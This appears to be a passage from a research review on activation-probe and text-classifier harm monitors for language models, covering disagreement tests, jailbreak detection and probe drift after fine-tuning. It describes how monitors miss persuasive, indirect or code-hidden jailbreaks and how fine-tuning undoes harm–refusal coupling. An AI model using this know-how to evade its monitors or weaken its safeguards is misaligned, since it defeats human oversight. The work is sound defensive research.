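One test is to take only harmful prompts and see whether those the model refused score higher than those it answered. Latent Guard, reading at the end of the request, scored the refused prompt higher than the answered one in 71% of pairs. But a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model, reached 62% after training on the same 200 prompts. Requests that sound worse tend to get higher scores from any classifier and more refusals from any model.

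Mishra and colleagues get around this by comparing models with each other. Suppose models A and B disagree about four prompts (the scores are invented):

| Prompt | Who refuses | Score from the text alone | Score from A's activations | Score from B's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how con artists win trust | only A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Write a murder scene involving poison | only A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
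| Explain how to pick a lock | only B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Write a cruel joke about a politician | only B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

There are four ways to pair a prompt that only A refuses with one that only B refuses. For each model, we compute the share of pairs in which the prompt it refuses has the higher score. This share is again an AUROC, but it measures how well the score predicts the model's refusals instead of harm.

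The text score ranks A's refused prompt higher in three of the four pairs, the exception being the lock and the murder scene. A's share is therefore 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The scores from activations do better. A's own scores rank its refused prompt higher in all four pairs, and B's own scores do so in three of the four. The disagreement statistic adds the two shares and subtracts 1:

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

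Here $\pi_{AB}$ is the share for A's scores and A's refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ is the share for B's scores and B's refusals. The text score gives 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0, and the activation scores give 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75.

Any score that doesn't depend on the model gives exactly zero. In each pair, it ranks one prompt above the other, which counts in favour of either A or B, and a tie counts as half for each. The two shares therefore add up to 1, even if the score closely follows alarming words or one model refuses much more often than the other.

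The statistic would be 1 for a score that matched each model's refusals exactly. Actual measures of a model's decision give much lower values, partly because the refusal labels contain errors. Mishra and colleagues got 0.45 when their score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word typical of refusals, such as "Sorry".

A value near zero doesn't prove that a score is a judgement of harm, because the test can miss a plan that all the models share. If every model goes along with the same excuse for fraud, no two models disagree about that prompt, so the comparison leaves it out.

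### Fifteen models, two places to read

Mishra and colleagues applied the test to 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They compared 38 *readers*, each a combination of a method, a training set and a position in the prompt. The methods included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions fitted to the model's own refusals. The two positions, which Zhao and colleagues had also compared, were the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply. A model computes the first word of its reply from its activation at the last token before the reply, so its decision has to be readable there.

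On 1,048 prompts from sources that the readers had not trained on, Latent Guard's disagreement statistic was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. These figures, like most of those below, are medians that exclude two models whose refusal labels were mostly wrong on the disputed prompts. The researchers labeled a reply a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so they mislabeled helpful answers that one of these models opened with "As an AI".

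Another test gave a similar result. It compared pairs of harmful prompts that equal shares of the other models had refused, where the model itself had refused only one of the two. Latent Guard ranked the refused prompt higher in 59% of pairs at the end of the request and 76% just before the reply.

This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different information, and extends it to many more models. Just before the reply, scores from the first 40% of layers were about as independent of the decision as scores at the end of the request, and the dependence grew from roughly the middle layers onward. Harm and the decision are also less cleanly separated for harmless prompts. At the end of the request, six models, mostly ones that refuse a lot, still gave higher scores to the harmless prompts they later refused.

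### The price of independence

The accuracy test used 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. Of the 536 harmless prompts, 300 had the same kind of jailbreak wrapping and 236 were ordinary requests with an alarming word or two, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

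A typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC for harm | Disagreement statistic | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 1 | 32.1% |
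| Latent Guard, end of request | activations | 0.62 | 0.05 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of request | activations | 0.81 | 0.09 | 31.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | activations | 0.78 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
| Word-count classifier | text | 0.75 | 0 | 23.9% |
| Sentence classifier | text | 0.81 | 0 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 0 | 39.5% |

In all 15 models, Latent Guard's reading at the end of the request ranked harm less accurately than the word-count classifier did. Latent Guard had only 100 training examples of each class, compared with the classifier's 2,000, but giving it the same 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe did much better with the larger training set, though no better than a small neural network trained on standard sentence embeddings, which summarise the text without using the monitored model.

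People who consider a model's concept of harm a sound standard predicted that it would be independent of the model's behaviour. At the end of the request it largely was, but most of the information the readouts found there was also available from the text. A company that wanted only this information could run a cheap text classifier and avoid the question of circularity.

The activations did help in two cases. On requests with a persuasive argument, the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a comparable classifier using sentence embeddings, and it was higher in every model. The other case was harmless prompts that sounded alarming. When the false-alarm limit was set using only those prompts, the linear probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. The sentence-embedding classifier, trained on the same examples, caught only 3 points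 more than the refusals.

That second advantage came with many more false positives. At the same threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless requests with jailbreak wrapping, while the models themselves refused only 4%. The probe had learned not to react to violent words, but it still reacted to elaborate instructions about fictional systems and privileged AIs.

### A better reading of the decision

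Latent Guard caught 44% of the harmful prompts when it took its reading just before the reply, while the models themselves caught 32%. But by that point its score was tracking the models' decision about whether to refuse. Directions built specifically to detect refusal did about as well, catching 40% to 45%.

Training on more labelled examples of harm also made some readers worse at this position. With 100 examples of each class, the linear probe caught 8 percentage points more than the refusals did. With 2,000, it caught slightly fewer, and its disagreement statistic fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The extra labels seem to have made the probe rely less on the refusal signal that made it useful. They should have helped if it had been reading a judgement of harm.

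The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a disagreement statistic of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 percentage points over the refusals. Those at 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points, and no reader fell between 0.18 and 0.25.

The two positions gave different results on a prompt asking for synonyms of "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only at the end of the request, presumably because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard repeated the mistake, flagging it just before the reply but not at the end of the request.

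A monitor that reads the model's decision to refuse can flag more harmful prompts than the model refuses only by also flagging some that the researchers counted as answered. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, a typical model refuses 320, and Latent Guard flags 94% of those, or about 301. It also flags 18% of the 680 that the model answers, or about 122. In total, it flags about 423 prompts, 103 more than the model refuses.

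Many of these "answers" may not have been failures. Mishra and colleagues had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that the list of phrases had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words not on the list. So part of Latent Guard's apparent advantage comes from the crude way refusals were counted.

But the audit sampled answers in general, and the answers Latent Guard flags may differ. The researchers read the openings of 12 flagged replies. Two refused, about half hedged or softened the request, and three or four complied outright, so the monitor does catch some real failures.

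Mishra and colleagues say that judging whole replies could overturn their interpretation, for example if most of the flagged answers turned out to be full compliance. Better labels would also count more replies as refusals, which would make the readings from the end of the request look even weaker by comparison. The researchers also acknowledge as limitations that about 24 false alarms per model set each threshold and that none of the readers combined information from many tokens.

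### Why Latent Guard looked better before

Zhao and colleagues had reported that Latent Guard performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 on different kinds of jailbreak. The two papers agree on where harm and refusal can be read, so they disagree mainly about how to test a monitor.

On a test containing only harmful jailbreaks, a monitor can score better by flagging more prompts, even if it also flags more harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues could reproduce the favourable result by setting thresholds on clean, harmless prompts. Their linear probe then flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, and Latent Guard flagged 30%. A company using either one would interrupt about a third of harmless users who phrased their requests unusually.

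Latent Guard's largest lead over Llama Guard 3 had been on persuasive requests to Qwen2. Mishra and colleagues found that persuasive framing barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked requests but lowered its scores below the threshold for flagging them. Of the requests it flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% when a persuasive argument was added. Its low score on the Qwen2 requests may therefore reflect its threshold more than its ability to detect harm. At the same false-alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 beat the original Latent Guard, read at the end of the request, in all 15 models.

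The retest also revealed a problem with the original examples of models accepting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues produced these examples by removing the template markers after the request. When Mishra and colleagues did the same, the models mostly became incoherent instead of compliant. For Llama-3-8B, removing the markers raised the number of harmful requests counted as accepted from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. This weakens the original evidence that activations mark a request as harmful even when the model helps with it. The new disagreement test kept the full template, so it doesn't depend on those examples.

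Mohammad's *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes HERALD, a newer monitor that tracks how a prompt's score along a harm direction changes from layer to layer. On jailbreaks, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 98.4, against 96.9 for the best guard model tested. HERALD therefore detects harmful prompts well, but agreement with harm labels can't show whether it measures the model's judgement of harm or its decision to refuse. HERALD uses the last token's activations and looks for scores that rise with depth. If this is the last token before the reply, the rise could partly reflect the model's developing decision to refuse, because Mishra and colleagues found that dependence on the decision also grows with depth there.

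### When a text classifier has the same blind spot

A monitor that is independent of a model's decision may still miss the model's failures. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, 297 still drew at least one reply that two automated graders both considered harmful.

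Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. On the indirect versions, Latent Guard caught 66% of the requests the model refused and 24% of those it answered. A probe that could weigh every token in the prompt caught 71% and 22%, so combining tokens did not close the gap here. Karne used judges, with human checks, to decide whether replies complied, so matching against a list of refusal phrases can't explain the gap.

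As predicted, a monitor and its model did tend to fail together. But circularity can't be the whole explanation, because four text classifiers that never read Gemma's activations also did worse on the requests Gemma answered than on those it refused. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused and only 4% of those it answered. Of 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than expected if their failures were independent.

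Karne's explanation is that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. For the 284 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded indirectly, its internal harm reading was 2.4 standard deviations lower with the indirect wording than with the direct wording. Karne also steered Qwen3Guard, one of the text classifiers, with a direction from indirect towards blunt wording. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 26%, with the text unchanged. With a direction learned entirely from harmless requests, it flagged 96%.

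Mishra and colleagues think this account fits the end of the request, where the monitor and the model may fail together because both respond to the same words. But just before the reply, the monitor shares the model's blind spots because it reads the model's decision. Developers can address a shared weakness in judging words by giving the monitor better examples, but if the monitor reads the decision, they need to have it read something else.

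Karne trained Qwen3Guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of both harmful and harmless requests. Its catch rate rose from 24% to 89% on indirect requests that Gemma answered. Without the harmless versions, the classifier learned to treat indirectness itself as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect requests, instead of about 1%. Even with them, it flagged 9% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 0.4%.

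This is good evidence for people who want to calibrate monitors from outside, since they predicted that engineers could weaken the link between a monitor's failures and the model's. Karne's remedy worked on text classifiers, but that study included no retrained activation probes. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the linear probe with 2,000 examples of each class stopped losing accuracy on persuasive requests, which suggests the approach can work for probes too.

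Mishra and colleagues got still better results with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. Given a written definition of harm, Jev caught 67% of the harmful reworded prompts at the models' own false-alarm rate, including 52% of those the models had answered. However, it requires a separate call for every prompt, and TypeSafe has not disclosed its size or training data. Persuasive wording also reversed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form.

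### Reading the reply

All these tests stop before the model has written anything. *HARC* gives a reason to keep measuring while the model responds. It compared three jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B, and only the one that gives the model a persona left the harm signal high at the end of the request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request pushed the signal below its level for harmless prompts, and one that hides the request in code left it close to that level.

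The harm signal then returned while the model was writing its reply. Over the first 32 tokens, the persona and rewriting attacks produced activations much like those for openly harmful replies. The code attack produced a weaker signal, but it was still distinct from the signal for harmless replies.

The researchers' method for finding this direction also avoids one source of circularity. They removed the refusal direction so that the model would write harmful replies, then compared those replies with harmless ones. Neither group contained refusals, so the difference between them couldn't simply be that one refused and the other complied. It could still reflect topic or style. No one has yet applied the disagreement test to readings of this kind.

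Guan and colleagues tested probes on replies as well as the prompts that led to them. Text monitors were somewhat more accurate than probes overall, but the gap was smaller when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the reply was still being written. The best probe caught 91% of harmful replies and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 95%, with false alarms on 5.8%, and needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation. Reading a model's internals can therefore be worthwhile because it takes so little computation, even when they are no better than the text for judging harm.

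Their most encouraging result was that blocking flagged replies stopped most jailbreaks after fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards. The probe, though, read the activations of a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, as it processed the weakened model's finished replies, so the fine-tuning could not have damaged the concept behind the probe. This is good evidence for using a second model as a check, but it doesn't establish that a weakened model can check itself. Running the second model also removes most of the savings in computation.

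### Tying harm to refusal on purpose

A developer may not want harm and refusal to stay separate. If a model registers harm and helps anyway, an obvious repair is to make it refuse whenever it registers harm. *HARC* does this during fine-tuning. For a harmful prompt, it measures how strongly the activation at the end of the request points along the harm direction, $p_{\text{harm}}$, and how strongly the activation just before the reply points along the refusal direction, $p_{\text{ref}}$. It then adds a penalty:

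$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $m$ is the level that both signals should reach. For example, if $m$ were 0.5, a jailbreak with a harm signal of 0.5 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all from the low refusal signal. For harmless prompts, a similar penalty pushes both signals down to zero or below. The method applies the same penalties to the first part of the reply and recalculates the directions every 200 training steps. After training, the harm and refusal directions were much more closely aligned with each other in the targeted layers and the layers after them.

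This cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts than before.

The researchers did not test how the method affects a harm monitor, but it removes the cases where a monitor is most useful, those in which the harm signal is high and the model is about to answer. A monitor on a coupled model would probably miss more of the failures that remain, which would raise the correlation between the monitor's failures and the model's.

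That can still be a good trade. If a monitor had caught half of Llama's original failures, the other half, 21.5% of the attacks, would have got through. After coupling, only 9.2% would get through even if the monitor caught none of the remaining failures. But the developer loses a warning that the model's conduct no longer matches its concept of harm.

Coupling also can't help where there is no harm signal. The attack that hides requests in code still succeeded 29% of the time against the coupled Llama model, and the activations it produced stayed close to those for harmless prompts. A monitor reading the same activations would also have little to detect.

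The coupling is also easy to undo, since an attacker who could fine-tune the model broke it with about 160 harmful examples. When the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, training a model to comply can weaken its refusals without weakening its harm signal. Once the two directions are closely aligned, the same training might weaken both, and a monitor that relied on the harm signal would stop flagging harmful requests just as the model began complying with them.

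## Does fine-tuning erase the concept or only move it?

Companies often change a model after fitting its monitors. A harm probe fitted in March may still be running in June, after the company has fine-tuned the model to write marketing copy. Whether the probe still works depends on how the fine-tuning changed the activations.

Fine-tuning may leave the concept of harm where it was, move it, or destroy the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the activations. If the concept moves, the activations still separate the two kinds of prompt, but the frozen probe misreads them. The two-dimensional probe from the first section can illustrate all three cases. It had the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 5.3. The average harmless prompt scored 2.8, and the average harmful prompt scored 7.8.

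| Effect of fine-tuning | Average harmless prompt | Average harmful prompt | Frozen probe's scores | Gap a new probe could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (6, 5) | 2.8 and 7.8 | 5 |
| All activations slide | (−2, 2) | (2, 5) | −0.4 and 4.6 | 5 |
| All activations turn by 90° | (−2, 2) | (−5, 6) | −0.4 and −0.4 | 5 |
| The difference disappears | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2.8 and 2.8 | 0 |

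If fine-tuning shifts all activations equally along the frozen probe's direction, the probe ranks prompts as well as before and its AUROC is unchanged, but the average harmful prompt can now score below the threshold and go unflagged. If fine-tuning instead rotates the difference between the harmful and harmless averages until it is perpendicular to the probe's direction, the probe gives both averages the same score, just as it does when the difference has disappeared. Distinguishing rotation from disappearance requires a new probe fitted to the new activations.

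### How often frozen probes fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two small open models, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the old probes on the changed models. Some of the changes were *quantization*, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The others were fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, or with *QLoRA*, which does the same on top of a quantized model. With four kinds of probe, six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 test cases.

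Probe AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counts as a large drop, in about 2% of cases after quantization, 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. Fine-tuning also pushed about one probe in seven below an AUROC of 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, while quantization never did. The difference makes sense because quantization is designed to preserve a model's outputs and fine-tuning is not.

Large drops were much more common for some concepts than for others. They occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harm probes, and 8% for probes fitted to XSTest.

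The 36% figure for harm probes (226 large drops in 630 cases) understates the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of those cases involved quantization. Quantization produced only 16 large drops across all four kinds of probe, so at least 210 of the 226 came from the 420 cases with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore caused a large drop in at least half of those 420 cases.

A small drop in AUROC can also hide a serious loss in detection. Harm probes lost a median of only 0.024 AUROC, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Duan also tested probes that read the model's replies in 12 cases. These lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for probes that read prompts, so monitors that read replies may need checking even more often.

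### Mending a probe without labels

In 42 cases, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information had mostly moved. But new probes need labelled examples, and Duan found a cheaper repair that uses the old model as a reference:

1. Take a set of prompts, without labels, and run each one through both the old model and the new one. Each prompt gives a pair of activations.
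2. Fit a map $A$ that turns each new activation into a close approximation of its old partner.
3. When a request $x$ arrives, take the new model's activation $\phi'(x)$, apply the map, and give the result to the old probe $h$. The score is $h(A\phi'(x))$.

Suppose fine-tuning rotated every activation by 90°, as in the table. One prompt's activation moves from (1, 2) to (−2, 1), and another's moves from (5, 3) to (−3, 5). Swapping the two numbers and then changing the sign of the second restores both, and we can find this rule without labeling any prompts as harmful. The same rule takes the average harmful prompt from (−5, 6) back to (6, 5), where the old probe again gives it a score of 7.8.

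Duan tried this in 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe still worked well enough to need no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The AUROC of harm probes returned to 0.954–0.958, slightly above the original 0.951. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and recovered almost all of it. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the scores worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt with itself.

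The standard for a repair was fairly lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Duan also tested only two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Still, people who want to calibrate the concept from outside predicted that scores would drift and that refitting would correct them, and the correction was easier than they had reason to expect. They also need someone to run the check, because a probe can go stale without any obvious sign.

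### A rotation that costs very little

The probes Tsatsos studied held up much better. Each of four base models had two fine-tuned versions, an ordinary assistant and a *distilled* model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples selected with the help of its reasoning model R1. The harm direction turned by 31° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the assistants. Yet the frozen probes' AUROC on XSTest fell by at most 0.011 and rose by at most 0.027.

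Some trigonometry explains why such a large turn does so little damage. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves with the same spread, whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If the two groups are round clouds and the line between their centres turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe registers a distance of only $d\cos\theta$.

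In the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly fitted probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.09. The direction had turned by 35°, so the distance for the frozen probe should be cos 35° ≈ 0.82 times as large, or 1.71. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.886, so reducing the distance by 18% lowers AUROC by only about 0.04.

The frozen probe actually scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. Tsatsos's explanation is that a probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction of the probe's weights. For example, each activation might have a third number that the probe ignores. If the difference between the two averages changes from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 3, 3), its direction turns by 31°, but the frozen probe's scores stay the same. A new probe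 could use the third number, but it would gain little if that number varied widely within both groups.

This explanation is tentative. The frozen probes did better than the cosine in all four distilled models, but in the assistants they did better in two families and worse in the other two.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated these by similar amounts. It seems to have moved much of the space, including the harm direction, so a large angle isn't evidence that training changed the concept of harm in particular.

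The choice of prompts probably helps explain why Duan's harm probes fared so much worse, because Tsatsos fitted every probe to XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were durable too. Token position may also matter. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, just before the reply, where Mishra and colleagues found that harm scores partly follow the model's decision to refuse. That would fit with the fact that Duan's harm probes degraded mainly when the fine-tuning concerned safety. But position can't be the full explanation, because the XSTest probes read the same position and mostly survived.

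### The ranking survives and the alarm fails

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. At the same threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A company that checked only the AUROC would have seen little change, even though many more of its users triggered false alarms.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines models whose safety training had been damaged by a small amount of fine-tuning. Across 72 combinations of models and conditions, frozen probes had AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995. But in 49 of the 72, the old threshold classified at most 60% of cases correctly, little better than chance. This is the slide shown in the table. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a frozen probe that stopped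 flagging harmful replies for the same reason.

Resetting the threshold with only harmless prompts, which are plentiful, produced accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97. A company would need at least some harmful examples to find out whether the reset had worked well.

These results also qualify Zhao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected its concept of harm. The findings are compatible because the concept may survive even when a deployed monitor that relies on it stops raising alarms.

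### When the information itself disappears

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found both movement and loss in small models. The movement was much like what Duan reported. In models trained on made-up stories, probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training, and a map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored it. Rotation alone recovered about half of what the probes had lost. The rest required stretching and mixing directions, so a single angle describes only part of what training does to a model's activations.

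The loss came from a different kind of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the descriptions. Dingeto trained the model itself to bring its activations closer to the rebuilt versions. Those versions lack details that the descriptions missed, so the training removed those details from the model. Newly fitted probes failed too, which means there was nothing left to realign. The model still predicted text as well as before, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the loss.

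That was an unusual training goal, but Dingeto also recorded a loss under ordinary training. A small language model, Pythia-160M, first received extra training that made it easy to read from its activations whether certain words had appeared recently. Dingeto then removed the extra training goal and continued with plain text prediction, fitting new probes at each check:

| Steps of plain text prediction | AUROC of newly fitted probes |
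|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98–0.99 |
| 250 | 0.83–0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 2,000 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Comparison model without the extra training | 0.77–0.80 |

Nearly everything the extra training had added was gone after 2,000 steps. Applying the extra goal at every tenth step preserved much of it.

Harm is a very different concept from recent words, and a broad concept of harm probably survives fine-tuning better because a model needs it to predict ordinary writing. Llorente-Saguer could detect the concept of harm in base models that had never learned to refuse. But safety training may add finer distinctions that text prediction doesn't require, such as telling a safe laboratory procedure from a subtly dangerous one. If a company then fine-tunes the model on marketing copy, the new task doesn't reward keeping those distinctions. Nobody has yet tested whether they fade in the same way.

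### Angles in place of coordinates

If fine-tuning mostly moves activations around together, a probe could avoid the problem by using only their positions relative to one another. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, chose several hundred fixed prompts as *anchors* and described every other prompt by its angle to each anchor:

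$$s(u, v) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

Here $u$ is the activation for the new prompt and $v$ is the activation for an anchor. With 300 anchors, each prompt is represented by 300 angles. Rotating all activations by 90°, as in the table, doesn't change the angle between any two of them, so a probe fitted to angles gives the same output. After LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning on refusal data, these probes kept more of their accuracy than standard ones.

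Probes fitted on one model also worked on another. The safety test measured how well a probe predicted whether Llama Guard 3 would classify a model's reply as unsafe. Probes fitted and tested on the same model had AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.875 on two sets of prompts. Probes carried over from another model, without any labels for the new one, still reached 0.864 and 0.836.

The models differed in size and came from several developers, yet they arranged prompts and replies similarly. This is some of the best evidence for Wentworth's claim that different minds learn similar concepts, and so for the view that a model's concept of harm is a sound standard. But the models' training text surely overlapped, and the harm labels all came from one classifier.

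The similarity also has limits. Probes for harmful replies did worse on some newer model families, with an average AUROC as low as 0.575 on one, though those models wrote so few unsafe replies that the figure is very uncertain. The failure was clearer in a test on mathematics. A probe that predicted whether a solution would be correct scored 0.52, barely above chance, when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe fitted to that model scored about 0.79. The model had the information in a form that the transferred probe could not use, so a failed transfer, like a failed frozen probe, is poor evidence that a concept has been lost.

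### Models that refuse alike and differ inside

All of these studies start from a working probe and test whether it still works after fine-tuning. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether two models that behave equally safely can differ internally. They used three sizes of Qwen1.5, an open model family. At each size, they gave one copy of the model safety training on 1,000 examples, and trained another copy on 1,000 harmful replies before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

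At several points in the reply, the researchers then translated each model's activations into the 20 words most strongly associated with them. Without being told which copy the words came from, a language model judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving one. For example, the words read from one model while it was refusing a request included "phishing".

The copies with a harmful past produced more such words on average at all three model sizes. The differences were small, at most about 0.11 extra words per list of 20, and for some kinds of harm these copies produced fewer. With a simpler method of translating activations, there was almost no difference in the smallest model.

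A more practical difference appeared when Yang and colleagues trained both copies on harmful examples again:

| Model size | Compliance after 200 harmful examples, safety training only | The same, with harmful training beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap had almost vanished after 800 examples. So safety training restored the behaviour without fully undoing the earlier training, at least in this model family. That supports looking inside models as well as testing what they do.

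A harm reading is also hard to interpret because a model may have words like "phishing" available because it recognises a danger, because it could readily help with it, or both. Yang and colleagues used a second round of judgements to separate words for harmful goals and methods from words that identify or prevent harm. An ordinary harm probe is fitted only to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it might give both copies the same high score for a phishing request and miss the difference between them.

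### Stability of harm, or of vocabulary

The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning moves the concept rather than erasing it. But nearly all of it relies on probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a probe can do that without detecting harm. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, by Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, follows Olmo 3 through its training and gives the clearest example. Its first test produced an AUROC of around 0.9 or higher even when the model's weights were random, because the harmful and harmless prompts used different words.

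A network with random weights has no concept of harm to preserve. If a probe scores 0.9 on that network before training and 0.9 after, both scores may reflect the test's vocabulary rather than a concept of harm.

Pace and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut by having a language model paraphrase the test prompts. Early in training, AUROC for some kinds of harm fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy violations it stayed close to perfect even with random weights. Sentence structure could also reveal which prompts were harmful. When the researchers took harmful and harmless prompts with matching structure and paraphrased the harmless ones, high early scores returned.

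Realignment cannot rule out that a probe is responding to particular words. A map that makes the new activations resemble the old ones restores whatever the old probe was using, including any sensitivity to the word "bomb". Some of Duan's repaired harm probes may therefore be responding to words as well as, or instead of, a concept of harm.

A text-only classifier is a useful baseline because fine-tuning the model doesn't affect it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of about 0.84, and the frozen probes beat it in 67 of 72 cases. Tsatsos's comparison is more demanding because XSTest puts alarming words in both its safe and unsafe prompts. The best text classifier reached only 0.728, while the frozen probes scored 0.875 to 0.942 on the distilled models. That lead of 0.15 to 0.21 is about the same as on the base models, so some information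 beyond vocabulary evidently survived the training.

It is less clear how much of the concept survived. On a second set of prompts, some toxic and others harmless but alarming-sounding, the advantage of the base models' probes shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was within the margin of error. The false alarms add to the doubt, because a probe that flags a third of alarming but harmless requests is responding partly to how a request sounds.

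### What realignment cannot show

Even if a probe passes all these tests, beating a text classifier and regaining its scores through realignment after fine-tuning, it still measures what the old model represented. If the old model treated misleading sales talk as harmless, a perfect realignment restores that mistake too. Dingeto points out that realignment corrects how a probe reads the model, and that whether the model stores the right content is a separate problem.

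Realignment can also leave a new mistake uncorrected. Suppose the company's fine-tuning on misleading sales conversations slightly rotates all the model's activations and also moves deceptive sales pitches in among the harmless prompts. If the company fits its map to general prompts, the map will correct the rotation but leave the deceptive pitches among the harmless ones.

The usual test would barely detect this. Suppose that before fine-tuning, all 100 harmful test prompts scored higher than every harmless one, and that two of the 100 are deceptive sales pitches. If those two now score like typical harmless prompts, each will outscore only half of the harmless prompts. The AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.99, a much smaller drop than the 0.05 that Duan counted as large.

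People who doubt that a system can be measured by its own concepts predicted that a probe would stay accurate on old tests but miss the harms that new training encouraged. None of these experiments tested that prediction, because none compared how well a probe detects harms the model had learned to commit with how well it detects other harms. The company could test it by labelling a few hundred of its own sales conversations and scoring them with both versions of the model.

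If the company includes sales conversations among the prompts for its map, the map may move them back to their old positions. The monitor would then flag them again, as the company wants, but the score would be weak evidence of whether the new model still uses the distinction. In Dingeto's experiments, probes could read content stored in a model almost perfectly even when changing that content had almost no effect on what the model did.

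## Can a model's values change so that harm no longer registers?

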